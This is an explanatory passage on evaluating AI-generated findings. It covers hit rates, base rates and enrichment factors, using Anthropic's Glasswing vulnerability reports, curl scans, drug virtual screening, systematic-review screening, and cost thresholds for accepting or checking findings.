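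Chance has little effect on rates from samples this large; the 95% interval for the 62.4%, for example, is 60% to 65%. How Anthropic selected the findings matters more. It prioritizes those of high and critical severity, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample of all candidates. In May, Anthropic multiplied 62.4% by the 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and predicted that nearly 3,900 would prove to be that severe. That prediction is sound only if the assessed findings resemble the rest, and the interval doesn't measure whether they do.

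Reviewing a random sample of 200 of the 31,590 findings that remained in November would be enough to estimate the hit rate of the remainder to within seven percentage points, whatever that rate is. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck, but the sample would add only about 3% to the reviews already done.

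Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported to maintainers or plans to report. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed and 245 withdrawn findings among the ledger's 2,736 entries in September. Withdrawn and duplicate findings outnumbered fixed ones, which Garrity argued casts doubt on the 91.4% hit rate that Anthropic claimed at the time. Garrity writes for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

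The ledger counts can't refute the 91.4%, because they describe a different set of findings. The 91.4% is a share of the findings that outside firms had reviewed. The ledger also contains findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without such a review, and there is no reason for it to contain reviewed findings that proved false.

The number of fixes is also a poor measure of how many bugs are real, because a real bug stays unfixed until somebody writes a patch. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The 202 fixes are therefore a rough minimum for the number of real bugs in the ledger.

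According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic may withdraw an entry because it retracted the finding, because the finding duplicated a known issue, or because an edit to the entry's details created a new entry. Only a retraction suggests that the finding was false. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before publishing its details, the ledger shows no reason, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart. But even if all 245 withdrawn findings had been false, they would have made up 9% of the ledger, about the false-alarm share that a hit rate of 91.4% implies.

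The ledger had grown to 7,349 entries by November 2. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixed, 419 withdrawn and more than 1,650 duplicates, up from two duplicates in September. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the bugs first. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

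Anthropic explicitly counts duplicates as true positives, so these repeats don't make its claimed hit rate wrong, but they make it less useful for a break-even calculation, where a repeat has no value. More than a fifth of the ledger entries are duplicates. If the same share of the reviewed findings were duplicates, which is unknown, the hit rate for distinct findings would be about 73% instead of 94.2%.

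Selection can affect severity ratings too. The November dashboard compares the ratings of Claude, Anthropic's model family, with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings in the ledger. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms also rated 1,373 (96%) high or critical. In May, only 69% of the valid findings had kept such a rating. The model may have improved, but the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic puts severe findings first, so those that the firms downgraded may be less likely to appear there. Maintainers were much stricter. Garrity found in September that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

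Like VulnCheck, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) questions the data, complaining that Anthropic expects people to trust its figures without seeing the details. The ledger partly answers this complaint. Each entry has a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that would no longer match if Anthropic changed the details before publishing them. Once a finding is published, outsiders can check that it is the one Anthropic originally recorded, but until then they can't judge whether it is true.

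### Two sets of findings in curl

Maintainers' verdicts on complete sets of findings avoid the selection problem. When Mythos Preview scanned curl in May, it reported five vulnerabilities that only the AI had "confirmed". The curl security team spent "a number of hours" on them (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

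One in five is a hit rate of 20%, with an interval from 4% to 62%. That interval is too wide to be much use for planning, but it excludes a hit rate of 90% under curl's standard. The scan did well by a looser standard, since Stenberg found barely any false positives among the roughly twenty bugs in the report.

In November, OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects that sign up, reported a larger set of 45 vulnerabilities in curl. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports the curl team's initial verdicts that 41 findings identified a real problem, but only five of these were vulnerabilities, none above low severity. The hit rate was therefore 91% for bugs, close to the rates Anthropic reports for Glasswing, and 11% for vulnerabilities. By the rule of three, up to about 7% of such findings could still be more serious.

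One of the four wrong findings had the issue backwards, and making the recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The project had also recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 findings it classed as ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. The 11% is therefore not strictly comparable with curl's older rates.

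The curl findings also show why a team should finish every check in a sample before calculating the hit rate. When VulnCheck looked in early November, curl had published 34 of the reports. It had confirmed six as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet decided on nine. The hit rate among the decided reports was 24%, more than twice the 11% rate after curl had decided on all 45.

### Why a benchmark's hit rate doesn't carry over

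A hit rate taken from a published benchmark instead of the sample is usually far too high. Benchmarks tend to contain many more real problems than ordinary material does, and the hit rate falls as the base rate falls, as in Axelsson's example of intrusion detection.

Conferences have begun to screen submissions for references made up by a language model, and the same problem affects tools that look for them. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested such tools on a benchmark of 2,526 references, some genuine and some with invented or incorrect details. Bad references made up 54% of the main test set, but the researchers consider about 2% realistic for real submissions.

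Applying Bayes' rule to three of the models they tested shows how much the base rate matters:

| Model | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Hit rate at a 54% base rate | Hit rate at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 2.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest hit rate of the independent tools, but if 2% of references were bad, about five in six of its flags would be false alarms. Its hit rate depends heavily on this base rate, which a conference can only guess in advance. The hit rate would be 9% if 1% of references were bad, and 33% if 5% were.

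The models rank in the same order by hit rate at every base rate, because the ranking depends only on each model's ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate. A benchmark can therefore show which tool will have the highest hit rate even when it greatly overstates what that rate will be in practice. That tool may not be the best choice, though, because Gemini misses more than half of the bad references. Where a miss would be serious, the extra checking that Claude Opus 4.7 requires may be worthwhile.

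Correcting for the base rate is not always enough, because the two error rates can also change. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in the main test set but 76% in a set of newer papers, many of which it could not have seen in training. A model may also change while keeping the same name. When Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September, its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 15%.

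Publishers have not agreed on whether a reference counts as a hallucination if it names a real paper but gives the wrong conference. Treating flags on such references as false alarms changes which tool ranks first.

A conference that has already run a tool on its own submissions can avoid most of these difficulties by checking a random sample of the flagged references. The share of the sample that turns out to be bad is a direct estimate of the hit rate, and calculating it does not require the base rate or the tool's two error rates. The conference needs a new sample whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of paper changes.

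## Comparing the AI with random selection and with other methods

Checking a random sample of an AI's list gives the list's hit rate, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed. A low hit rate can still be much better than random selection. Suppose an AI flags 100 of a program's 10,000 functions, and 6 of the 100 are flawed, a hit rate of 6%. If the program contains 20 flawed functions in total, the base rate is 0.2%, and someone picking functions at random would check about 500 for each flaw on average, compared with about 17 from the AI's list.

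Drug researchers make this comparison routinely. In virtual screening, a computer ranks a library of chemical compounds by how likely each one is to act on a target, usually a protein, and a laboratory tests a small number from the top. Researchers judge the ranking by its enrichment factor, which is the hit rate among the selected items divided by the base rate. For the top share x of a list of N items, n of which are true:

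enrichment factor = (true items in the top x / xN) / (n / N)

In the example this is 6% / 0.2%, or 30. The factor also equals the sensitivity divided by the share of items selected. The AI caught 30% of the flaws by flagging 1% of the functions, which again gives 30.

The factor has a ceiling, which *Structure-Based Virtual Screening* gives as the smaller of 1/x and 1/base rate. Here those are 100 and 500, so the ceiling is 100. A perfect ranking would put all 20 flaws among the 100 flagged functions, for a hit rate of 20%. If 5% of the functions were flawed, the ceiling would be 20, and no AI could match the factor of 30 in the example. Enrichment factors are therefore hard to compare across cut-offs and base rates.

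Checking is worthwhile if the enrichment factor is greater than the break-even hit rate divided by the base rate. With a break-even hit rate of 2%, the AI in the example needs a factor of 10, and it has 30. Where flaws are rarer, the same factor may not be enough. *Prodrug-ML* classes enrichment factors between 20 and 40 as "very high", but the table shows that the hit rate can still be low with a factor of 30. The base rates come from random testing on three drug targets, as quoted in *Pharmacophore Models and Pharmacophore-Based Virtual Screening*, and the last column assumes a break-even hit rate of 2% for all three.

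| Target | Base rate | Hit rate with a factor of 30 | Factor needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glycogen synthase kinase-3β | 0.55% | 16.5% | 3.6 |
| PPARγ | 0.075% | 2.3% | 27 |
| Protein tyrosine phosphatase-1B | 0.021% | 0.6% | 95 |

Sometimes the ceiling shows in advance that a list can't be worth checking in full. If only one of the 10,000 functions were flawed, the AI would need a factor of 200 to break even, but a list of 100 functions can't have a factor above 100. Only a list of 50 or fewer could be worth checking in full.

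The enrichment factor ignores the order of the items within the list. Truchon and Bayly made this criticism in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* (2007) and proposed a measure called BEDROC (Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of receiver operating characteristic), which rewards early hits. A true item at rank r adds e^(−αr/N) to a sum S, which is then rescaled so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1:

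BEDROC = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

A larger α gives more weight to the top of the list. At the common setting of 85, the top 2% of the ranking contributes 80% of the score, according to *DrugCLIP* (2023). Suppose the AI ranks the 14 flaws it missed in the bottom half of the 10,000 functions. If the six it caught are at ranks 1 to 6, BEDROC is 0.32, and if they are at ranks 95 to 100, it is 0.14. The enrichment factor is 30 in both cases. The order within the top 100 matters only if the checker may stop before checking them all.

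### Tests on new candidates

The most convincing evidence comes from prospective tests, in which the AI selects candidates before anyone knows which are true, and researchers then test them. DeMeo, Nesbitt and colleagues (2025) ran two such tests for *Active learning framework leveraging transcriptomics identifies modulators of disease phenotypes*. Their model, DrugReflector, uses patterns of gene activity to predict which compounds will make a cell develop in a chosen direction. In one test they looked for compounds that would make blood stem cells develop towards platelet-producing cells, and in the other towards red blood cells. For comparison, they tested compounds picked at random from their inventory.

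| Desired cells | Hits among AI-selected compounds | Hits among random compounds | Enrichment factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet-producing | 21 of 107 (19.6%) | 1 of 87 (1.1%) | 17 | 2.3 to 124 |
| Red blood | 13 of 81 (16.0%) | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 14 | 1.8 to 102 |

The intervals, which use a standard approximation for the ratio of two rates, are so wide because random selection produced only one hit in each comparison. With a second random hit, the factor of 17 would have been 8.5. The model clearly did better than random selection, but these tests can't show whether the gain was modest or very large. Testing more of the model's choices would barely narrow the intervals. To get 20 random hits at a base rate of about 1.1%, the researchers would have had to test about 1,700 random compounds.

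The hits also need to be confirmed in further tests. When DeMeo and colleagues retested hits on cells from two more donors, 13 of 15 worked in both donors in the platelet test, but only 5 of 10 did in the red-cell test. By that stricter standard, the second hit rate would be about 8%.

DeMeo and colleagues then used their results to refine the description of the cell change that they gave the model. Of 85 newly selected compounds, 22 (26%) were hits. They describe a further twofold gain, but this hit rate is only 1.3 times the earlier 19.6%. The twofold figure comes from comparing the top 100 compounds in the old and new rankings, and seems to include hits they had used for the refinement.

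A method can greatly outperform random selection and still have a very low hit rate. In *Pocket Crafter*, researchers tested 2,029 compounds designed with generative AI and found seven hits, or 0.34%. This was 12.8 times the hit rate of an earlier laboratory screen of 1.1 million compounds under similar conditions, which implies about 300 hits in that screen. Finding each hit took 290 tests with the AI-designed compounds and about 3,700 in the earlier screen. But each AI-designed hit was more expensive if obtaining and testing a new compound costs more than 12.8 times as much as testing one from an existing collection.

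Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024) propose a much higher threshold in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*. They argue that a virtual screen needs an enrichment factor of around 1,000 to produce results similar to a laboratory screen's, because laboratory screens regularly test hundreds of thousands of random compounds while virtual screens typically suggest hundreds for testing. That threshold is right for a laboratory that wants as many hits as a full screen would provide, but one that needs only a few good starting points could manage with far less enrichment.

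Small tests are also unreliable for comparing one computer method with another. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports a search of 1.7 billion compounds for inhibitors of a bacterial enzyme. The researchers tested 1,521 of the compounds and found twice the hit rate of an earlier search of 99 million, from which they had tested 44. Five of those 44 were active, a hit rate of 11% with an interval from 5% to 24%, which includes the doubled rate. When the researchers drew smaller samples from the 1,521, the hit rate became stable only in samples of several hundred compounds.

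### Which alternative to compare with

Random selection is a fair baseline if people would otherwise select at random. DeMeo and colleagues chose it because the pharmaceutical industry mostly tests whole libraries without ranking them first. Hardly anyone looks for software bugs by checking functions at random, so an AI bug finder should have to beat the team's existing method.

Suppose a simple rule, such as flagging functions that handle memory in a risky way, also picks out 100 of the 10,000 functions, and five of them are flawed. The AI's list shares 20 functions with the rule's list, including all five flawed ones, and contains one flaw that the rule missed. A team that has already checked the rule's list has 80 of the AI's findings left, of which one is real. This hit rate of 1.25% is below the 2% break-even. The AI's enrichment factor is still 30, but its list is not worth checking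 after the rule's. If the rule had missed all six of the AI's flaws, the AI's list would have been well worth checking.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared co-folding with docking. Co-folding uses AI to predict the joint shape of a protein and a compound bound to it. Docking, the older method, uses simplified physics to fit compounds into a protein and is about 10,000 times faster. The researchers tested how well each method's scores separated active molecules from inactive ones, using molecules that laboratories had already tested after docking searches. The percentages are the chance that a method scores a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing would achieve 50%.

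| Target | Active molecules | Docking | Boltz-2 (AI) | AlphaFold 3 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 201 of 506 | 79% | 84% | 56% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 247 of 1,293 | 77% | 68% | 61% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 205 of 541 | about 71% | about 71% | 46% |

Boltz-2 seems more useful than random selection on all three targets, but it did better than docking on only one, worse on another and equally well on the third. Kim and colleagues caution that docking had an advantage because it was used to select the molecules. This may not have helped docking, however, because selecting mostly high-scoring molecules leaves smaller differences between their docking scores, which normally makes a score look less informative. The two methods' scores were only weakly correlated, so co-folding might still identify some active molecules that docking ranks low.

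A baseline taken from another experiment can exaggerate a gain. The company Deep Origin found that 56 of the 183 compounds it selected for an enzyme called CD73 were active, a hit rate of 30.6%. It compares this with about 0.3% in an earlier screen that used another AI model, AtomNet, which makes the gain about a hundredfold. But AtomNet's average hit rate across all the targets in that project was about 7%, and CD73 was one of its worst results. Against the average, the gain would be about fourfold. Neither comparison isolates the model's contribution, which would require testing both models on the same target, with the same compound library and standard of activity.

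### Easy tests and unknown base rates

Testing new compounds is expensive, so researchers often evaluate a method by mixing known active compounds with decoys, which are presumed to be inactive, and checking whether the method ranks the active ones first. The result depends heavily on the choice of decoys.

Brocidiacono and colleagues analysed results from DUD-E, a popular benchmark with an average of 61 decoys for each active compound. This ratio limits the usual enrichment factor to about 62, far short of the 1,000 they are looking for. They also built their own benchmark, BayesBind, which uses random compounds instead of decoys. The docking program AutoDock Vina reached a median enrichment factor of 32 on DUD-E, measured at the most favourable cut-off with a formula that doesn't have this limit. It reached about 3 on BayesBind.

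They suggest two reasons for the difference. The active compounds in DUD-E bind unusually tightly, which makes them easier to recognise. DUD-E also takes its active compounds and its decoys from different databases, so a machine-learning model can exploit subtle differences between the databases without learning anything about binding. A bug benchmark would have the same weakness if its flawed functions came from one project and its harmless ones from another.

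A very simple method can expose such problems. Brocidiacono and colleagues tested one that only looks up the most similar examples in its training data. It beat every other model on BayesBind, which suggested that some test cases were too similar to the training data. After they removed the targets on which it did best, its median factors were still 20 and 7 on the two parts of the benchmark. No other model exceeded 6 on either part, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a method from 2020 came second, ahead of supposedly better ones from 2023 and 2024, after researchers removed the overlap between training and test data.

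The formula that Brocidiacono and colleagues used is also helpful when nobody knows the base rate, which is the usual situation in software:

enrichment factor = share of known true items above the cut-off / share of random items above the cut-off

A software team could run its AI on 50 functions as they were before the team fixed a bug in them, and on 1,000 functions picked at random. If the AI flags 15 of the 50 (30%) and 10 of the 1,000 (1%), the factor is 30. If a sample of the AI's findings then shows a hit rate of 6%, the base rate must be about 0.2%. Measuring that base rate directly would take far more work, because a random sample of 500 functions would contain one flaw on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. However, the AI may have seen the old bugs and their fixes in training, and bugs already found may be easier to spot than those that remain. Either would make the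 factor too high and the estimated base rate too low.

### Work saved when almost nothing may be missed

A virtual screen can succeed even if it misses most of the active compounds. The authors of a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a medical question, need to find nearly every relevant one among thousands of search results. They measure an AI's contribution by the reading it spares them:

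work saved over sampling at 95% = share of records left unread when 95% of the relevant ones have turned up − 5%

The formula subtracts 5% because someone reading in random order would also have about 5% of the records left after finding 95% of the relevant ones. If reviewers have to read 3,000 of 10,000 records to reach that level, the work saved is 70% − 5%, or 65%. The enrichment factor is only 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3, yet the reviewers avoid most of the reading.

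Spiero, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies*, simulated this with ASReview, a program that keeps re-ranking the unread records as the reviewer accepts or rejects each batch. In reviews of treatments and prevention, ASReview saved 61% to 90% of the work, although only 2.4% to 5.7% of the records read were relevant. In reviews of prognosis (how patients' illnesses develop), 11.5% to 40% were relevant, but it saved only 32% to 60% of the work. Relevant records were much more common in the prognosis reviews, and reviewers have to read those however good the ranking is. The difference in work saved was smaller, but still present, on a measure that corrects for this.

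At 30 seconds to screen each record, the program would have saved 17 to 76 hours on each treatment or prevention review. But the simulation could stop as soon as it had found 95% of the relevant records, because Spiero and colleagues already knew which ones were relevant. Reviewers working on a new question don't know how many relevant records exist, so they can't tell when they have reached 95%.

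A language model can also exclude records outright. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, estimated that three small models voting together would reduce the workload by 79% to 91%. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing workload saving in LLM-assisted screening*, object that this assumes nobody checks the excluded records. If setting up the models takes negligible time and every record takes equally long to read, the actual saving is:

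saving = 1 − (records kept + q × records excluded) / all records

Here q is the share of excluded records that people check anyway. If the models exclude 86% of the records in a review, checking a tenth of those reduces the saving to about 77%, and checking all of them reduces it to zero. Whether checking is necessary depends on which of the original reviewers' decisions the models are judged against. The models missed 6% to 10% of the records that the reviewers had kept after reading titles and abstracts, but none of the studies that the reviewers included after reading the full text.

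People also miss relevant articles. A single human reviewer finds 86% of them and correctly excludes 79% of the others, according to a published estimate used in *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026). Averaged over six reviews, the small language model Llama 3.1 8B found about as many relevant articles as a human reviewer would, and Naïve Bayes, a much older and simpler method based on word frequencies, found more. Both excluded fewer irrelevant articles than a human reviewer would. Naïve Bayes first had to learn from articles that people had already sorted, while the language model could start on a new review with only the review's written criteria.

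## Setting the threshold for accepting, checking or dismissing a finding

In the simplest case, someone who receives a finding can either act on it as if it were true, perhaps by changing the code or treating the patient, or dismiss it. Acting on a false finding has a cost C_FP (for a false positive), and dismissing a true one has a cost C_FN (for a false negative, or miss).

If the finding is true with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)C_FP on average and dismissing it costs pC_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

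p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *A Bayesian Measure of the Probability of False Discovery in Genetic Epidemiology* (Wakefield, 2007) gives the example of a study in which missing a real link between a gene and a disease is four times as costly as reporting a false one. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, so the researchers should report some links that are probably not real.

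Each cost is the difference in payoff between the wrong action and the right one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers a bank that can approve or refuse a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. For a $1,000 payment, C_FP is $40 ($20 for annoying the customer plus $20 of lost earnings) and C_FN is $1,020. The bank should refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above 3.8%. For a $20 payment, the threshold is 34%.

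When a miss can be fatal, the threshold may be far lower. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of rural Burkina Faso, calculates that treating a child is worthwhile once the probability of malaria reaches 0.3%, if only deaths are considered. Including the cost of treatment raises the threshold to 1.1% or 5.4%, depending on the monetary value placed on preventing a death.

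The break-even hit rate is a special case of this rule, in which "acting" means having an expert check the finding. C_FP is then w t0, the time wasted on a false finding, and C_FN is V − w t1, the net value lost by ignoring a true one. Substituting these into the threshold gives the earlier formula. But the threshold applies to each finding separately, while a hit rate is an average over a list.

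### Why the best cut-off can give mostly false alarms

An AI may attach a suspicion score to each item instead of a probability. Signal detection theory states the same rule for scores. By Bayes' rule, p is above the acceptance threshold when:

likelihood ratio > (1 − base rate) / base rate × C_FP / C_FN

The critical likelihood ratio is the prior odds against a problem, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. If 1% of items have a problem and a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the critical ratio is 99 × 1/50, or 1.98.

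Turning this into a cut-off requires knowing how far apart the scores of real problems and harmless items are. The usual measure is d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at x standard deviations above the harmless average is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to 1.98 gives:

x = d′/2 + ln(1.98) / d′

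With d′ = 2, the best cut-off is 1.34 standard deviations above the average for harmless items. The table compares it with three other cut-offs for 10,000 items, 100 of which have a problem. The last column adds the false alarms and the misses, with each miss converted to an equivalent number of false alarms.

| Cut-off | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Hit rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
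| 0.50 | 93 | 3,055 | 3.0% | 3,389 |
| 1.34 | 74 | 890 | 7.7% | 2,165 |
| 2.00 | 50 | 225 | 18% | 2,725 |
| 3.30 | 10 | 5 | 67% | 4,519 |

The best cut-off flags about 75% of the real problems and 9% of the harmless items, so only about 8% of the flagged items are real problems. A cut-off of 3.30 flags only items that are more likely than not to have a problem. This produces far fewer false alarms but costs more than twice as much, because it misses 90 problems. A detector with the best cut-off may therefore produce mostly false alarms.

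An average hit rate can also look high enough when the cut-off is too low. The acceptance threshold here is 1/51, or about 2%, and at a cut-off of 0.50 the whole list has a hit rate of 3.0%. But lowering the cut-off from 1.34 to 0.50 adds only 19 real problems and about 2,165 false alarms. The added findings have a hit rate of 0.9%, so acting on them loses money. A team can detect this by checking a sample of the findings that only just passed the cut-off.

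### Accepting surprising hypotheses

Genetic epidemiologists, who look for links between gene variants and diseases, developed a version of this rule after reporting many links that later proved false. In 2004 Wacholder and colleagues proposed the false positive report probability (FPRP), the probability that a statistically significant link is not real:

FPRP = α(1 − π) / (α(1 − π) + (1 − β)π)

Here π is the probability of the link before the study, α is the significance level, and 1 − β is the study's power. The formula gives the false-alarm share among hypotheses as plausible as this one.

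Wacholder (2004), in *When is a finding in molecular epidemiology ready for prime time?*, considers a speculative hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.1%. Of 100,000 such hypotheses, 100 would be true and 99,900 false. With perfect power and the usual 5% significance level, all 100 true hypotheses and 4,995 of the false ones would produce significant results. The false positive report probability (FPRP), the share of significant results that are false positives, is therefore about 98%.

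To apply the rule, researchers choose in advance the highest FPRP they will tolerate, such as 0.2 or 0.5. They then estimate the prior probability, pick a plausible effect size to calculate the power, and compare the resulting FPRP with their limit. In Wacholder's example, lowering the FPRP to 0.2 requires a significance level of 0.00025 instead of 0.05. The evidence has to be about 4,000 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

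*XPG gene rs751402 C>T polymorphism and cancer risk*, which pools results from 22 publications, shows how much the prior matters. The table gives the false positive report probability (FPRP) for two of the paper's associations under different priors.

| Link | p-value | Prior 25% | Prior 1% | Prior 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cancer (two copies of the variant) | 0.04 | 11% | 80% | 98% |
| Gastric cancer (at least one copy) | below 0.001 | 0.1% | 2% | 16% |

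Both results are statistically significant by the usual standard. With a limit of 0.2, a researcher who thought each link had a 1% chance of being real beforehand would accept only the link with gastric cancer.

The limit reflects how much worse a false claim is than a missed link, and 0.2 makes sense if it is four times as bad. Wakefield objects that this ratio is often wrong for a scan of the whole genome, which should produce a long list of candidates for further study. A stricter limit suits a study of a few chosen genes, where following up each result costs more. The same AI-generated hypothesis could therefore be good enough to investigate but not to publish.

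The FPRP also tends to make results look more reliable than they are. It uses the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, which includes much stronger results that did not occur. In a hypothetical example from Wakefield, the data are 150 times more likely if the link is real than if it is not, according to the FPRP method. Wakefield's own method, which uses the observed result itself and allows for a range of effect sizes, makes them only 9 times more likely. If the prior probability of a real link is 1%, the probability that the link is false is 40% by the FPRP method and 92% by Wakefield's. A researcher with a limit of 50% would accept the link using the FPRP method but reject it using Wakefield's.

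In *A critique of the false-positive report probability*, Lucke calls the derivation of the FPRP unsound and shows that the method can rate a link as probable even when the observation is many times more likely if there is no link. One reason, as Kuo, Vsevolozhskaya and Zaykin (2015) note in *Assessing the Probability that a Finding Is Genuine for Large-Scale Genetic Association*, is that the FPRP can never exceed the prior probability that there is no link, so no result can count against a hypothesis. They propose a replacement that also uses the exact p-value. The FPRP is still useful for rejecting weak claims, because a result that fails even this lenient test usually shouldn't be accepted.

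### Adding the option to check

Most people who receive a finding can also check it before deciding. Suppose a check costs c and always gives the right answer. Whoever checks then pays c and makes no mistake, so the three options have these expected costs:

- Dismissing costs pC_FN.
- Checking costs c.
- Acting without a check costs (1 − p)C_FP.

Checking is better than dismissing when p is above c / C_FN, and better than acting when p is below 1 − c / C_FP. Between these limits, checking is the best option.

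For example, suppose a needless code change costs $1,000 and a missed vulnerability costs $50,000. The table shows how the band narrows as checks become more expensive.

| Cost of a check | Dismiss below | Act without checking above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.02% | 99% |
| $100 | 0.2% | 90% |
| $500 | 1.0% | 50% |
| $900 | 1.8% | 10% |
| $980 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The band vanishes when the two limits meet, which happens at:

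c = C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN)

At that point both limits equal the acceptance threshold for two actions. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* calls the cost of checking at that point the "maximal test cost". If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, this maximum is only slightly below C_FP, the cost of acting needlessly, so a check is pointless once it costs about that much. If adding a harmless safety test to a function takes ten minutes and proving that the function needs one takes a day, a developer should add the test without checking. It matters that the test is harmless, though, because the change recommended in one wrong finding from the curl scan would have created a vulnerability.

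### Checkers who make mistakes

Human checkers confirm some false findings and reject some true ones. Doctors have the same problem with diagnostic tests. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the limits for an imperfect test, which Pauker and Kassirer first derived in 1980. Let s be the share of true findings that the checker confirms, and f the share of false findings that the checker wrongly confirms. Then:

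lower limit = (f C_FP + c) / (f C_FP + s C_FN)

upper limit = ((1 − f) C_FP − c) / ((1 − f) C_FP + (1 − s) C_FN)

These reduce to the limits for a perfect check when s = 1 and f = 0. In the $100 row of the last table, a checker who confirms 90% of true findings and 5% of false ones lowers the upper limit of the band from 90% to 14%, but raises the lower limit only from 0.2% to 0.33%.

The checker would reject one in ten real vulnerabilities, and each one missed would cost $50,000. If a finding has a 50% probability of being true and the checker rejects it, the probability falls only to about 10%, still well above the 2% acceptance threshold. The team should make the change whatever the checker concludes, so the check is a waste of money.

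Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, base their method on the principle that a check has value only if it can change the decision. They consider AI agents that act on stored information, such as a shipping address saved sixty days ago. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a check gives the right answer 90% of the time. A confirming check lowers the chance that the address is wrong to 1.2%, and a contradicting one raises it to 50%. If shipping to a wrong address costs less than twice as much as not shipping, the agent should ship even after a contradicting check. If it costs more than about 82 times as much, the agent should not ship even after a confirming one. Checking can be worthwhile only between these two cost ratios.

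In simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues' method spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved any harmful actions. The checks were automatic queries, so the saving may differ with human checkers.

A checker's mistakes also limit how reliable the accepted findings can be. If a share h of the findings on a list are true, the share of confirmed findings that are true is:

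h s / (h s + (1 − h) f)

The next table applies this to a checker who confirms 90% of true findings.

| Hit rate before checking | True among confirmed, if f is 5% | True among confirmed, if f is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 3.5% | 15% |

Like a detector, a checker with the same error rates gives much worse results when few of the findings are true. On a list with a 2% hit rate, 90% of the confirmed findings will be true only if the checker wrongly confirms no more than about one false finding in 490. Checkers may not be that accurate where even specialists disagree, as they did about one of Aletheia's proofs.

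Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem, so *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a study of AI systems that check claims against documents, separately reports how often each system approves unsupported claims. On an evenly mixed list of true and false findings, a checker who confirms 99% of the true ones and 19% of the false ones is right 90% of the time, and so is a checker who confirms 81% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. But if only 2% of the findings are true, about 10% of those the first checker confirms are true, compared with 62% for the second.

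A second opinion on each confirmed finding can make confirmations much more reliable. On the list with a 2% hit rate, a checker with f at 5% confirms only about 7% of the findings, so having a colleague recheck those adds little work. If the colleague is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, 87% of the findings that both confirm are true, up from 27% with one checker. However, the pair confirms only 81% of the true findings instead of 90%.

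Böttcher and Felder also assume tests make independent errors, but warn that results may be correlated in practice. Two people who read the same persuasive report may well make the same mistake. If the colleague wrongly confirms half of the false findings that the first checker let through, the share of confirmed findings that are true rises only to 40%.

### Using a cheap check to ration an expensive one

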